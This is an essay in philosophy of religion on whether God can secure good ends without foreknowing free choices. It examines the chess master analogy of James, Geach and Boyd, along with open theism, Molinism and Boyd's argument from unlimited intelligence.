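# Securing good ends without foreknowing free choices: the chess master argument and contingency planning

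## Guiding the world when free choices are not known in advance

Providence, in the theology of Judaism, Christianity and Islam, is God's guidance of the world toward good ends. Believers in all three religions have commonly held that God made the world for a purpose and will achieve it. Many also hold that people choose freely, often badly, and that their choices help decide how history goes. A minority view, which has drawn wide attention among philosophers since 1994, adds that God does not know in advance what people will freely choose. Philosophers of religion ask whether such a God can still make sure that things end well. The same question arises for any agent, here called the planner, who wants to bring about a good end while others choose freely and nobody knows their choices in advance.

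Suppose Anna's telephone will ring at nine tomorrow morning, and she will either answer it or let it ring. (The ringing telephone comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* (2004).) Her brother has gone into hospital, and the caller wants to be certain that she will know by evening. Anna's choice is free in the strong sense that she really can do either thing, and the caller does not know which she will do. If the news can reach her only through that one call, no plan can make the end certain while her choice remains free and unknown to the caller, because she can let the phone ring and the caller knows nothing about her that would point to a better hour.

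The difficulty disappears if we give up the assumption that people choose freely. Theological determinists hold that God causes everything that happens, including human choices, so on their view God can be certain that Anna will answer. But as Frigerio and De Florio (2021) point out in *Divine Foreknowledge and Providence*, God then seems to be the origin of the evil people do. A second option is to give the planner advance knowledge of free choices, though how much this helps depends on the kind of knowledge. The last option is to give up certainty and work for an end that may never come. The theologian Sanders (2021), in *Providence in Light of an Open God and an Open Future*, accepts this for God, who on his account hopes for things without having guarantees of them. Critics such as Bruce Ware reply that this leaves believers with a fragile hope.

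Frigerio and De Florio see a general trade-off: the more libertarian freedom a theory grants human beings, the less possible God's government of history seems. A contingency plan, which specifies the planner's response to every situation that others' free choices could produce, seems to escape this trade-off. Whether it does depends on what knowledge the planner lacks and what the planner wants to achieve.

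### What makes a choice free and a future contingent

Libertarian freedom is the power to settle which of several possible actions one takes, with nothing beforehand determining the choice. Anna has this freedom about answering the phone if she has the power both to answer and to refrain, and if neither her circumstances, her character, nor God has already determined which she does. On the rival account, compatibilism, Anna answers freely as long as she does what she wants and nothing stops her, even if something outside her control caused her to want it. If her freedom is compatibilist, God could therefore guarantee that she freely answers by giving her the right desire, but he could not do so if it is libertarian.

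Libertarians need not say that every decision is free in this sense. Anna may have become unable to ignore a ringing phone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Open Theism* notes that a person may still be responsible for an act their character now determines, if earlier free decisions formed that character. A planner may therefore have to prepare for far fewer open choices than the total number a person makes in a lifetime.

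A future contingent is an event that could still either happen or not happen. Rhoda's *Open Theism* (2024) defines the term more precisely, using "a future" to mean one complete way that events could unfold from the present on. A future is causally possible if it fits everything that now constrains what can happen: present conditions, stable laws of nature, and any supernatural causes at work. A future contingent is an event that occurs in some causally possible futures but not in others. Rhoda's example is a sea battle, which is contingent until the admiral gives an irrevocable order to attack. From that moment, the battle occurs in every causally possible future.

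So an event is contingent at a particular time, and it can stop being contingent before it is due to happen. If the line to Anna's house goes dead overnight, none of the possible futures includes her answering at nine, and she has lost that choice without deciding anything. The planner can also remove some futures and keep others by cutting the line or doing anything else that guarantees a result.

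### Ways of knowing a free choice beforehand

Many theists have held that God has infallible knowledge of one complete, settled future, including every free choice. The theologian Gregory Boyd named this exhaustive definite foreknowledge. Rhoda distinguishes two claims within it. The first is that God's knowledge covers the whole future and cannot be mistaken. The second is that, among all the ways events could unfold, there is already one, the "unique actual future", that will come to pass.

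Foreknowledge raises a problem for freedom when it is infallible. A friend who knows Anna's habits may know, in the everyday sense, that she will answer, but this does not threaten her freedom, because she could still prove the friend wrong. Suppose instead that yesterday God infallibly believed that Anna would answer. Nobody can now change what God believed, since it is past, and nobody can make the belief false. It seems to follow that nobody, including Anna, can now prevent her from answering, and if she cannot do otherwise, she does not answer freely.

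Philosophers broadly agree that the conclusion follows from the premises but disagree about whether the premises are true. Some deny that God holds beliefs at particular times, and others deny that everything in the past is beyond our power in the way the argument requires. In *How We Could Have Libertarian Free Will*, Balaguer and Chan (2025) use eternalism, the view that past, present and future events are all equally real, to argue that libertarian freedom is compatible with infallible foreknowledge. *Divine Providence and Models of Theism* (Echavarría and Guillon, 2025) introduces a collection in which Katherin Rogers appeals to God's eternity to reconcile free choices with a robust providence, while another contributor argues for a God who takes risks.

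Knowing what will happen and knowing what would have happened in other circumstances would differ greatly in their usefulness to a planner. Simple foreknowledge is only the first kind of knowledge. A God with simple foreknowledge knows that Anna will answer the phone at nine, and knows it because she will, but does not know what she would have done had it rung at ten. Many philosophers doubt that simple foreknowledge is any use for planning, since nobody can use the knowledge that something will happen to make something else happen instead.

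Middle knowledge is knowledge, held before deciding what to create, of what each possible free creature would choose in each circumstance. Its defenders, called Molinists after the sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina, place it between God's knowledge of everything possible and God's knowledge of what will happen given the decision to create. It would include, for example, the truths that Anna would freely let the phone ring if it rang at nine and would freely answer if it rang at ten. A planner who knew this and wanted her to answer could call at ten, without forcing her.

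Even this planner has limits. Leftow (2025), in *Perfection and Providence*, stresses that on the standard Molinist view God discovers these conditional truths and does not choose which of them hold. If Anna would freely let the phone ring at every hour of the day, God cannot get her to answer freely by choosing when it rings. More fundamentally, opponents object that nothing seems to make such conditionals true. Anna's circumstances do not determine what she does in them, and if they never arise, no act of hers settles which conditional is true.

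### What open theists deny and what they keep

Open theism is the view that God faces a future with several real possibilities and does not know which free choices people will make. Many open theists reject the charge, often made by critics, that such a God is missing some information. They say that there is no unique actual future. Nothing is yet the case about whether Anna will answer, so God overlooks no truth in not knowing it. Others, including Richard Swinburne, have held that there is a truth about Anna's answer which God cannot know. Rhoda (2013), in *Open Theism and Other Models of Divine Providence*, thinks this second version concedes too much to the critics, since it allows that some truths are unknown to a being whose knowledge should be as great as possible.

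Rhoda defines the common core in terms of three kinds of openness:

- The future is *causally* open when more than one future is causally possible.
- It is *epistemically* open when nobody, God included, infallibly knows of any one future that it is the one that will come to pass.
- It is *providentially* open when nobody, God included, has selected a single future to be the actual one.

He also defines openness in what exists and in what is true, but leaves both out of the core because open theists can differ over them. The three core kinds are enough to distinguish the rival views. Theological determinists hold that the future is closed in all three ways. Molinists hold that it is causally open, since Anna really can do either thing, but that God knows which future will come and chose it by choosing to create these people in these circumstances. Open theists hold that the future is open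 in all three ways.

God remains powerful on this view. Rhoda defines theism as including the claim that God freely created the world out of nothing and can intervene in it without any creature's cooperation. He includes the power to intervene to distinguish open theism from process theism, in which God can influence events only by persuasion. He adds that God could have had exhaustive definite foreknowledge by creating a world in which causes determine everything. On this account, God lacks such foreknowledge because of the kind of world God chose to create. God set the initial conditions, the causal constraints and policies for interacting with creatures, and left some of the details of history to them.

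A contingency plan would fit into those policies. God cannot know which future will come but, according to Grössl (2025) in *Providence as “Responsible Risk-Taking”*, does know the set of all possible futures. A planner who knows everything that might happen is much less ignorant than one whom events can surprise.

### Controlling events and securing ends

Rhoda's definition of providential openness rules out only the selection of a single complete history, so the histories that remain possible can still all have something in common. Let *F* be the set of futures that are causally possible once the planner's policies are in place, and let *E* be the set of futures in which the end comes about. The planner secures the end by making sure that every member of *F* belongs to *E*, however many members *F* has, whereas controlling every event would mean reducing *F* to a single member. Boyd's comparison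 of God with a chess master, who can be sure of beating a beginner without knowing how the beginner will play, depends on this difference.

Anna's caller can also plan for either choice. The caller decides tonight to tell Anna the news by phone if she answers, and to go to her house at noon and tell her there if she doesn't. If we assume for the moment that the visit cannot fail, Anna will know the news by evening in every possible future. That outcome is therefore not a future contingent, although her answering still is, since it happens in only some of those futures. The caller can know that Anna will have heard the news by evening without knowing whether she will answer, and Anna chooses as freely as before. Grössl makes the corresponding point about God, who on the open view foreknows whatever happens in all possible futures.

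The argument depends heavily on the assumption about the visit, since a human caller may fall ill on the way or find nobody home. Open theists hold that God can act without anyone's cooperation, which gives God fallbacks that do not depend on further free choices. The God of process theism, who lacks this power, might have a response ready for everything Anna could do but none that was sure to work. It is a further question when a planner can use such power without making people's choices less free.

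Theologians call the two aims "meticulous" and "general" providence. As Rhoda uses the terms, providence is meticulous if God ordains every detail of creation, and general if some events occur that God has not ordained. Sanders describes general providence as setting broad parameters without micromanaging what happens inside them. Open theists are not the only ones who separate God's goals from the details. Echavarría (2025) argues in *Aquinas on Providence, Control, and Divine Simplicity* that God can control the fundamental goals of creation while relying on creaturely causes whose effects God does not determine in advance.

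Frigerio and De Florio object that only the result counts in chess, whereas in Christian belief every life along the way has its own value, so a providence limited to the final outcome falls short of a constant rule over the world. The objection has force against any plan with a narrowly defined end. Anna's caller ensures that she knows by evening but does nothing about her morning of ignorance. A planner can reply by adding requirements to the end, such as that she hears by noon or from someone kind. But each addition makes *E* smaller, which makes it harder to keep every possible future inside it.

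Some ends cannot be secured by any fallback. Suppose the caller wants Anna to freely forgive her brother. The caller can tell her he is ill, drive her to the hospital and leave the two of them alone, but she can still refuse. If she could not, her forgiveness would not be free in the libertarian sense. Sanders likewise says that God cannot guarantee that a particular person will respond to God's goodness.

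Open theists disagree about whether God can guarantee something less specific, such as that some people or other will respond. According to Grössl, the disputed guarantees are that intelligent life would appear, that a certain number of people would come to love God, and that the incarnation would take place. Boyd thinks God could guarantee at least some of the central events surrounding the life and death of Jesus. Grössl is more doubtful. He argues that to guarantee even a minimum number of people who freely love God, God would have to be ready to force someone to love, which is logically impossible.

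## The chess master in James, Geach and Boyd

The comparison of God with a chess player predates the current debate about open theism by more than a century. The American philosopher and psychologist William James used it in a lecture to divinity students at Harvard. The British Catholic philosopher Peter Geach used it several times in the 1970s, and Gregory Boyd used it around 2000. All three hold that God can be certain of the result without knowing the moves beforehand, but they differ over how much of the result God settles in advance and what God still has to do during the game.

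### James's expert and novice

James (1884) spends most of his lecture *The Dilemma of Determinism* defending the claim that the present leaves more than one future really possible. For example, he could walk home by Divinity Avenue or Oxford Street, and nothing before his choice settles which he will take. He calls such a choice a matter of chance, meaning only that nothing else guarantees how it will turn out. Near the end, he addresses a worry he expects his listeners to have, that if human choices are matters of chance, the fate of the universe seems to depend on them and no providence could govern it.

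James replies by imagining a chess expert who plays a novice and intends to win. The expert cannot foresee exactly what the novice will do on any turn, but knows every move the novice could make and knows in advance how to answer each with a move that "leads in the direction of victory". Whatever course the game takes, the expert infallibly checkmates the novice in the end. The novice stands for free human beings and the expert for "the infinite mind in which the universe lies".

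A creator who planned a universe in this way would leave some events to chance, so that nothing settled them until they happened. The creator's own responses would be what James calls "contingently" determined, because the creator would choose them only after seeing how the chance events turned out. The final result would be certain from the start. In the phone call example, Anna's answering is left to chance, the caller's visit at noon is contingently determined, and Anna's knowing the news by evening is certain. Like us, the creator would at any moment know some things as facts and others only as possibilities, and would learn the details as events happened.

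James adds in his notes that this creator must exist in time. A timeless mind would see at once how every open question had turned out, so nothing would be merely possible for it, and James dismisses such a mind as a "gratuitous fiction". He also accepts that the creator's moves are miraculous interventions, though they need not be spectacular. God might hold back possibilities that work invisibly and add up slowly, or might inspire some people to counteract what others do. In another note, James reduces the number of moves the creator has to prepare for. He says free will means only that more than one of the alternatives that really tempt a person is possible, not that everything physically conceivable is a live option.

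In the lecture, James is rather vague about what end is guaranteed. He says the creator could be certain that the world was "safe" and would come home at last. Yet he has just described a world that its own members can injure by acting wrongly, and has said that a mere chance of its being altogether good is worth having even if that never comes about. If he means both, the guaranteed end must be something God can still reach after people have acted badly, rather than a history without wrongdoing. James claims only that free will and providence are compatible, and does not argue that such a God exists.

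### Geach's master who never improvises

In *Logic Matters* (1972), Geach imagines a chess master who plays twenty opponents at once without looking at a board. *God in Check* (2011), a blog post, quotes the passage. The master knows so much more about chess than his opponents that he can deal with any moves they make without needing to improvise or deliberate. Geach sees "no evident contradiction" in supposing that God's changeless knowledge governs the world in the same way, whatever people choose to do.

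Geach's word "changeless" separates him from James, whose creator waits for events and learns from them. In *The Future*, Geach (1973) denies that God passes through successive mental states. He thinks a God affected by events would be a remarkable inhabitant of the world, not its creator. His chess master must therefore have nothing left to decide once play begins. The philosopher Richard Creel developed the idea in 1986, writing that God's will can be "indexed to possibilities rather than actualities", a phrase *God in Check* also quotes. On this view, God decides eternally what to do in each situation that could arise, without waiting to see which one does.

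Anna's caller, who decides on both responses tonight, likewise has no decisions left for tomorrow but must still find out whether she answers. Geach tries to show that God's knowledge can track events without God changing. It was right to say in 1942 that God knew Hitler was alive, and in 1972 that God knew Hitler was dead, but the change was in Hitler. Geach compares this to the number twelve, which stopped being the number of the apostles when Judas left and became it again when Matthias joined, without itself changing. The comparison is not wholly convincing, because a number does not have to respond to anything, whereas a player who answers a move must somehow take account of it.

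In *The Future*, Geach also makes the bolder claim that if he were playing Bobby Fischer, the world champion at the time, Fischer might announce beforehand that he would win and that he would give mate with a certain pawn. Fischer would need no new strategy to do this. In *Providence and Evil* (1977), which *God in Check* also quotes, God is the supreme Grand Master, and some of the players knowingly help his plan while others try to hinder it. God names the square on which he will promote a pawn to a queen and deliver checkmate, and then does so.

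Geach includes the Grand Master's announcement because God makes promises in the Bible. Geach holds that God cannot fail to redeem Israel, because he can neither undo the fact of having promised to do so nor break his word. On Geach's account, God knows the future somewhat as people know what they themselves are going to do. This knowledge consists in his perfect control over the future, not in seeing future events. When the Grand Master names the square, he is declaring an intention that nobody can frustrate.

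Geach rejects middle knowledge for a related reason. He thinks it absurd that God should look at what people would do in various hypothetical circumstances and then choose among the results, because what is merely hypothetical is not there to be seen. He says there can be conditional decisions but not "a conditional vision". A contingency plan consists only of conditional decisions, so Geach can hold that God has a complete plan without knowing what anyone would freely do.

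### Geach's changing future

Geach agrees with open theists that there is no single settled future for God to know, just as there is no fraction equal to the square root of two. But unlike other open theists, he also says that what is going to happen can change.

Geach argues for this from the idea of prevention. Suppose that 135 people are on an aeroplane that is going to crash, and the pilot's prompt action saves them. The pilot prevented something, but it wasn't anything that happened, since the crash never took place. Geach concludes that the pilot prevented what *was going to* happen. Before the pilot acted, those people were going to die, and afterwards they were not, so the pilot changed the future. Geach rejects the natural reply that they were going to die only in the sense that they would have died if nothing had prevented it. He thinks this explanation is circular, because to prevent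 something is to stop what was going to happen.

Patrick Todd (2011), in *Geachianism*, turns these remarks into a theory, while warning that it may go further than Geach would have. Consider the statement "Anna will answer the phone at nine", made the evening before:

- On the usual view, if the statement is true that evening, it stays true until nine.
- On the view of many open theists, it is not true while her choice remains open. It can become true if something settles the matter, and after that it cannot stop being true.
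- On Geach's view, it can go from true to false and back again at any time before nine.

Suppose Anna is going to answer, but at eight a neighbour calls her away for the morning. God believed the evening before that she would answer, and believes at half past eight that she will not. According to Todd, God was right both times, because the future changed in between.

Jonathan Kvanvig, the only philosopher Todd found who had critically discussed the theory in print, offers another account of prevention. On his account, preventing something means causing it not to happen when it otherwise would have, which requires no change in the future. Todd objects that this definition counts far too many things as preventions. If most people in Los Angeles had stayed up all night, drowsy drivers would have caused extra crashes the next day. On Kvanvig's definition, the residents prevented those crashes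 by going to bed at the normal time, which sounds wrong. Geach can say that nobody prevented the crashes because they were never going to happen.

An awkward case for Geach's account is a worker who falls from a skyscraper into a safety net that was there all along. We naturally say that the net prevented the worker's death, although the worker was never going to die. Todd replies that the theory is about one event preventing another, and a net is not an event. Kvanvig also objects that the theory doesn't fit how we talk about predictions. If surgeons save a boy whom everyone expected to bleed to death, we say afterwards that the prediction was false, not that it was true and later stopped being true. Todd accepts that this counts against the theory, though not decisively.

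If the future can change, God could know that something is going to happen and yet it might not, which might seem to threaten providence. Todd answers that a wise God would rest the most important plans only on what must happen, not on what is merely going to happen. Likewise, a caller who somehow knew this evening that Anna was going to answer would still arrange the visit, in case the future changed overnight. Todd concludes that Geach's God is "in the exact same providential situation" as the God of other open views, so Geach's theory of time makes it neither easier nor harder to explain how God governs the world. The Grand Master's certainty must come entirely from being prepared for every line of play.

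Todd claims one practical advantage for the theory, that a God who knows what is currently going to happen knows what to prevent. But a chess master who knows which move an opponent is currently going to play must still prepare for the others, because the opponent can play a different one instead.

### Lucas's rug-maker and Boyd's confident player

The English philosopher J. R. Lucas used a different comparison in 1976, which Grössl quotes alongside the chess player. A father works at one end of a rug and his children at the other. The children do not follow his instructions exactly, but he is so skilful that he alters his own end to work each mistake into a changing pattern. Lucas infers that God "does not, cannot, have one single plan for the world" from which human errors and sins carry us ever further away.

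This father changes his design as he goes, which Geach's master never has to do. That difference would disappear if the father had thought of every possible mistake beforehand and chosen a pattern to suit each. A larger one would remain, because he would still not be certain to finish any particular rug. As Grössl describes it, the mistakes may look in the end as if they had been part of a complex design from the beginning, but on Lucas's account they were not. James's creator, by contrast, intended the final result from the beginning, even though he left the steps toward it undecided.

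Boyd (2000) used the chess master in *God of the Possible* to present the open view to lay readers, and Boyd (2001) worked out the comparison in detail in *Satan and the Problem of Evil*. He was writing for evangelical Christians, many of whom thought that a God without foreknowledge of free choices would be too weak to rule the world. In a hostile review, *The Impossibility of God of the Possible*, Mayhue (2001) maintains that Boyd's position diminishes God, and cites the theologian Robert Strimple, who likens the God of such views to a "well-meaning but essentially powerless grandparent".

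Boyd turns the charge of weakness against those who make it. We would ordinarily call a chess player insecure, he says, if she could be sure of winning only by knowing in advance or controlling all her opponent's moves. A wise and confident player needs neither, because she can anticipate every move her opponent might make and every reply open to her. She does not know how long the game will last or which moves she will make, and she may have to risk some of her pieces against a formidable opponent. But she is certain to win, and she deserves praise for winning by wisdom rather than by following a blueprint of her opponent's moves.

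James's expert faces a novice, and Geach's master knows vastly more than any of his opponents, but Boyd allows for a strong opponent. He relies instead on God being prepared for every possibility. Whatever happens was always possible, so an omniscient God has always known that it might happen. ReKnew's *The God Who Over-Knows The Future* summarises why Boyd thinks God can prepare for so much. An infinitely intelligent being can attend to each possibility as though it were the only one.

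The argument about insecurity concerns only what a player needs. If a planner can be sure of winning without foreknowledge, lacking it is no weakness, but it does not follow that having it would be one. A defender of the traditional view can say that God foreknows every move and would have won without that knowledge. The argument also depends on the player being able to win without knowing the moves. If she could not, her wish to know them would be ordinary prudence. Boyd therefore needs a separate reason to think that the victory is certain.

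Boyd's God faces only the risks he chooses to face, because he decides how much room free agents have. He could have avoided risk altogether by allowing only one course of events, but Boyd thinks this would have ruled out freedom and, with it, the possibility of love. Boyd therefore needs people themselves to do the deciding, but James does not. It matters to James that something is really decided here and now, but he says it is "entirely immaterial" to his scheme whether God leaves the open possibilities for himself to decide later or hands them over to human beings.

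### How much each version promises

The weakest claim about a planner is that it has an answer to every move, which means only that it has a contingency plan. A beginner could memorise a rule that gives a legal reply in every position and still lose every game.

Lucas claims that for every series of mistakes the children make, there is some pattern into which their father can work them, although which pattern depends on the mistakes. James and Boyd make the stronger claim that there is some one end that God can reach on every possible course of events. The two claims differ in the order of "every" and "some". A contingency plan that achieves what James and Boyd describe is a winning strategy, and its success is sure, meaning that no possible course of events leads to failure.

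In the notation used earlier, James and Boyd claim that every future in *F*, the set still possible under the planner's policies, is also in *E*, the set in which the end comes about. Lucas's claim can take the same form if *E* includes every future in which the mistakes fit into some pattern or other. But this makes *E* very large, so the claim is easier to satisfy.

Geach's announced checkmate is the strongest of these claims. Let *A* be the set of futures in which God wins exactly as he announced, with the named pawn on the named square. *A* is only a part of *E*, and every member of *F* now has to belong to *A*. A player who can always win may not be able to win with one particular pawn, since the opponent may capture it, and is more likely to try after hearing the announcement. God also cannot settle for another victory if the announced one becomes difficult, because on Geach's view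 he cannot break his word. Geach made a weaker claim in the 1972 passage, where the master can deal with any moves but names no square.

James's claim could be nearly as strong as Geach's, depending on how detailed an end the creator has in mind. James says the end may be "just what he intended it to be from all eternity", and a creator could intend something as specific as mate with a particular pawn without telling anyone. Boyd's player is certain of victory, but Boyd does not say in the chess passage what would count as victory for God. Winning the free love of human beings would be a much more demanding victory than outlasting every opponent.

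## Boyd's argument from unlimited intelligence

Boyd thinks God is certain to win because God's intelligence has no limit. He argued this in a journal paper of 2003, which his own website carries as ReKnew's *Neo-Molinism and the Infinite Intelligence of God* (2007). Boyd (2015), in *The Open Future, Free Will and Divine Assurance*, gives a shorter version. There he defends a promise that many Christians find in Paul's letter to the Romans, that God can work all things together for good. Critics say that a God who does not know what people will freely do cannot make this promise, because some suffering might then serve no purpose at all. Boyd's reply runs as follows:

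1. People prepare less well for many possible events than for one certain event.
2. This is because their intelligence is finite, so each extra possibility leaves less of it for the others.
3. God's intelligence is unlimited, so God can attend to every possibility as if it were the only one.
4. God is therefore as ready for each thing that might happen as he would be if he knew that it would happen.
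5. So a God who knew a single settled future would have no advantage over a God who faces an open one.
6. Whatever happens, then, God has had a plan since the foundation of the world for bringing good out of it, and that good is as perfect as if God had allowed the event for its sake.

Boyd illustrates the first two steps by comparing an important chess game against a strong opponent with work on an assembly line, which is less stressful because the worker knows exactly what is coming. The number of cases also grows quickly. If Anna's caller had to reach twenty relatives, each of whom might or might not answer the phone, the caller would have more than a million combinations to plan for. A human caller would prepare for a few likely ones, but a mind without limits could give every combination as much thought as the human gives to one.

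Boyd infers how good the result will be (step 6) from how well prepared God is (steps 4 and 5), without a further premise.

### Three kinds of statement about the future

To explain what God knows about an open future, Boyd starts from a traditional argument for exhaustive definite foreknowledge. Every factual statement is either true or false, and an omniscient God knows which are true. The future can be completely described by statements that each event will or will not happen. Therefore, God knows the whole future as settled.

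Boyd thinks open theists can escape this conclusion without denying that statements about free choices are true or false, and without saying that some truths are hidden from God, because the mistake lies in the description of the future. He recognises three kinds of statement about any future event:

- Anna will certainly answer the phone at nine.
- Anna will certainly not answer the phone at nine.
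- Anna might and might not answer the phone at nine.

Exactly one of these is true at any given time. Boyd thinks people overlook the last because they assume that "will certainly" and "will certainly not" are contradictories, so that one of them must be true. He says they are only contraries, which cannot both be true but can both be false. The contradictory of "Anna will certainly answer" is "it is not the case that Anna will certainly answer", which means that she might not.

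Boyd puts this into symbols in an appendix. Let *Z(S)* mean that *S* will determinately happen, and *Q(S)* that it is indeterminate whether *S* will happen. Then *Q(S)* is true exactly when *Z(S)* and *Z(not-S)* are both false. Where *S* is Anna's answering, God knows that *Q(S)* is true while her choice is open, and he misses no truth about whether she will answer. If the line goes dead overnight, *Z(not-S)* becomes true instead, and God knows that.

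The Molinist philosopher William Lane Craig complains that Boyd is speaking a private language. Craig says that in ordinary English it makes sense to say that something will happen but might not, since this only means that it will happen contingently. Hess (2015) defends Boyd in *Arguing from Molinism to Neo-Molinism* by looking at how philosophers treat "would" and "might".

Hess uses the philosopher David Lewis's account of "would" and "might", which compares possible worlds, or complete ways things could have been. Suppose nobody tosses a certain coin. "If someone had tossed it, it would have landed heads" is true if the coin lands heads in *all* the worlds most like ours in which someone tosses it. "It might have landed heads" is true if it lands heads in *some* of them. If nothing determines how the coin falls, it lands heads in some of these worlds and tails in others, so it is false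 that it would have landed heads and false that it would have landed tails, but true that it might have landed either way. On this account, "would" rules out "might not". Molinists also hold that whatever will happen is what God already knew would happen in those circumstances, and Hess concludes that "will" rules out "might not" as well.

Craig has endorsed Lewis's definition of "might," on which "Anna might answer" means that it is false that she would refuse. He also holds that, for any free choice in fully described circumstances, either the person would make it or the person would not. So whenever it is false that Anna would refuse, it is true that she would answer. Together, these two views make "Anna might answer" equivalent to "Anna would answer," which nobody believes.

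Hess has shown that Craig must give something up, but Craig can keep his belief in a settled future. A Molinist can drop Lewis's definition. More simply, a believer in a unique actual future can accept that it is not *certain* that Anna will answer, in the sense that nothing yet determines it, and add that she will in fact answer. Boyd's three kinds of statement leave out this possibility because he has put "certainly" into the first two. With them he states the open view clearly and shows that it is consistent with God's knowing every truth, but he does not prove that the future is open. The argument from unlimited intelligence does not need that proof, because it requires only that God know everything that might happen, which Boyd's opponents also believe.

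### The neo-Molinist form of the view

In the 2003 paper Boyd applies the same idea to what people would do in circumstances that may never arise. On the Molinist view, God knows that Anna would let the phone ring at nine and answer it at ten. Boyd says Molinists have ignored another kind of truth, such as "if the phone rang at nine, Anna might and might not answer". He calls his own position "neo-Molinism" because it adds these truths to middle knowledge. By 2008 he no longer liked calling them "counterfactuals", because the word suggested that they were contrary to a settled future.

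Boyd keeps some of the Molinist's "would" statements. He thinks they can be true of people whose characters determine what they do, whether God gave them that character or they formed it through their own choices. Suppose Anna could get into the habit of answering every call until she was unable to ignore one. God knows from eternity that if she freely took this path, she would answer at nine, but not whether she will take it. Boyd holds her responsible for what she does because of a character she acquired, but not for what she does because of one God gave her.

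This answers the objection that nothing makes the Molinist's conditionals true. On Boyd's account, either God's decision or the person's earlier choices make a "would" statement true, and where neither does, only "might" statements hold. The drawback is that God can no longer choose one complete history to create. He creates a limited set of possible histories, the set called *F* earlier, and free creatures determine which one comes about.

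Boyd argues that God loses little control by not foreknowing free choices. A Molinist God cannot simply collect everyone's best choices into one world, because he does not control what people would freely do. A world in which someone chooses splendidly in one situation may also be one in which the same person chooses terribly in another. Boyd's God and the Molinist God must therefore both work with bad choices, and Boyd says that both can prepare a perfect response to them from eternity.

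But the Molinist God sees the complete set of choices before creating anything and can reject it, whereas Boyd's God sees only the range within which choices will fall. If two histories in *F* differ greatly in value, Boyd's God has to accept whichever one occurs. Boyd replies that nobody can show that the Molinist God had a better world to choose. That is a fair reply to someone who claims to know that he did, but he may still have had one.

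### Could an unlimited mind work out the choice?

If God's intelligence has no limit, it may seem that God could work out what Anna will do. Astronomers predict eclipses from the positions of the Sun and Moon and the laws of motion. A far greater mind with far more information might predict a telephone conversation in the same way.

If Anna is free in the libertarian sense, even an unlimited mind could not work out her choice from what comes before it. Let *h* be the entire history of the world up to the moment she chooses, including her thoughts, her character and the state of her brain, together with the laws of nature. A way of working out her choice is a rule that takes *h* and gives an answer. Since her choice is free, *h* is the same whether she goes on to pick up the phone or lets it ring. The rule therefore gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in one of them. A cleverer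 rule would fail in the same way, because *h* would still be its only input. At most, an unlimited mind could learn from *h* how likely each choice was, if there are such likelihoods.

Craig thinks that describing the circumstances fully removes the doubt about what a free person would do in them. The philosopher Dean Zimmerman, whom Hess quotes, replies that adding details makes no difference if they leave the situation as undetermined as before. Zimmerman has the better argument, because more detail helps when someone doesn't know a cause, and here nothing in the circumstances causes one choice rather than the other.

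In an early book of letters to his father, Boyd writes that people create the reality of their decisions by making them. *Beyond the Bounds* (Piper, Taylor and Helseth, 2003), a collection of essays against open theism, calls this the clearest statement of the view.

The argument about *h* shows only that God could not get foreknowledge by reasoning. Many traditional theists hold instead that God simply sees future choices, or that he knows all truths by nature. In his introduction to *Beyond the Bounds*, Justin Taylor follows Craig in defining omniscience as knowing every truth and believing nothing false. If there is already a truth about what Anna will do, a God who is omniscient in this sense knows it, even if he could not infer it from the past. So Boyd can consistently say that God has unlimited intelligence and lacks foreknowledge, but only if Boyd has other grounds for thinking the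 future open.

### Being ready and having a good enough response

According to step 2, we find it hard to prepare for many possibilities because our attention is divided. This is surely part of the explanation, but people also run short of time, money and materials, and one preparation can get in the way of another. Boyd recognized this in the 2003 paper on ReKnew, where he says he is inclined to agree that God might have to spread his resources thin, though not his intelligence, and that Molinism may offer an advantage here. The 2015 paper does not repeat the concession, and says there is no functional difference between how a God of unlimited intelligence anticipates a possibility and how he anticipates a certainty.

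Hess defends Boyd's logic but rejects this step in *Some Remarks on Neo-Molinism, Infinite Intelligence, and Providence* (Evangelical Philosophical Society, undated). He denies that God can prepare for every possibility as effectively as for a certainty. He also denies that God could guarantee his ultimate purposes if they depend on free decisions.

Even if step 4 is true, step 6 does not follow from it. Suppose a flood has closed every road to Anna's house and the telephone line is dead. Someone with unlimited intelligence but ordinary powers would see immediately that there was no way to reach her. Similarly, a perfect chess player who takes over a hopeless position is prepared with the best reply to every move, but will still lose to an opponent who plays correctly, because no available reply is good enough.

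For each situation *s* that could arise, let *R(s)* be the set of responses God could make. Let *t* be the least good result that would keep God's promise. Unlimited intelligence enables God to find the best response in *R(s)*, however many situations there are, but it does not add responses to *R(s)*. Step 6 also requires that, for every possible *s*, the best response in *R(s)* leads to a result at least as good as *t*. This depends on what God can do, what situations creatures can bring about, and how high *t* is.

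Boyd can appeal to God's power to fill this gap. A God who made the world out of nothing has many more responses available than a caller or a chess player. But Boyd also holds that God cannot take back freedom once he has given it, which rules out some of the most useful responses, such as stopping a murderer who is about to act. Grössl objects that the chess player and similar analogies do not explain exactly how God can secure an outcome. Keeping humanity from destroying itself, for instance, might require God to stop someone from starting a third world war.

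A better way to fill the gap is to appeal to God's choice of which world to create, made before people choose anything. Boyd says God based this choice partly on how he could weave people's free acts into his plan. God could therefore have examined each set of possible histories he might create and rejected any set containing a situation he could not answer well enough, so that the world he did create would contain only problems he could handle.

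The philosopher David Hunt objects that the God of open theism could lose even at rock-paper-scissors. Both players show their hands at the same moment, so having a reply ready for each of the opponent's choices doesn't help. Hess answers that God decides which games to enter and which options to leave open. If losing to Satan would harm God's plan, God can allow Satan to choose only between rock and scissors, and then play rock himself. God will draw or win, and Satan still has a real choice.

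Hess's answer succeeds, but God avoids losing because he has the power to remove an option. It takes very little intelligence to see that rock is safe once paper is unavailable. To extend this to the whole world, Boyd would have to assume that some set of possible histories contains all the freedom God wants to give and only situations that God can answer well enough. Unlimited intelligence guarantees that God would find such a set if there were one. Boyd gives no argument that there is, and the more freedom God wants creatures to have, the less obvious it is that such a set exists.

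### With a purpose, but not for one

In *The Blueprint Worldview*, published in The Other Journal, Boyd wants to replace the belief that God has a specific good reason for everything he causes or allows. He introduces this belief with a conversation between the pastor John Piper, one of the editors of *Beyond the Bounds*, and Piper's eleven-year-old daughter. On 1 August 2007, a highway bridge a few miles from Boyd's house had collapsed during rush hour, killing thirteen people. Piper wrote that night that he had asked his daughter what purpose God might have had for not holding up the bridge, and she had said that God wanted the people of Minneapolis to fear him. Piper approved of her answer.

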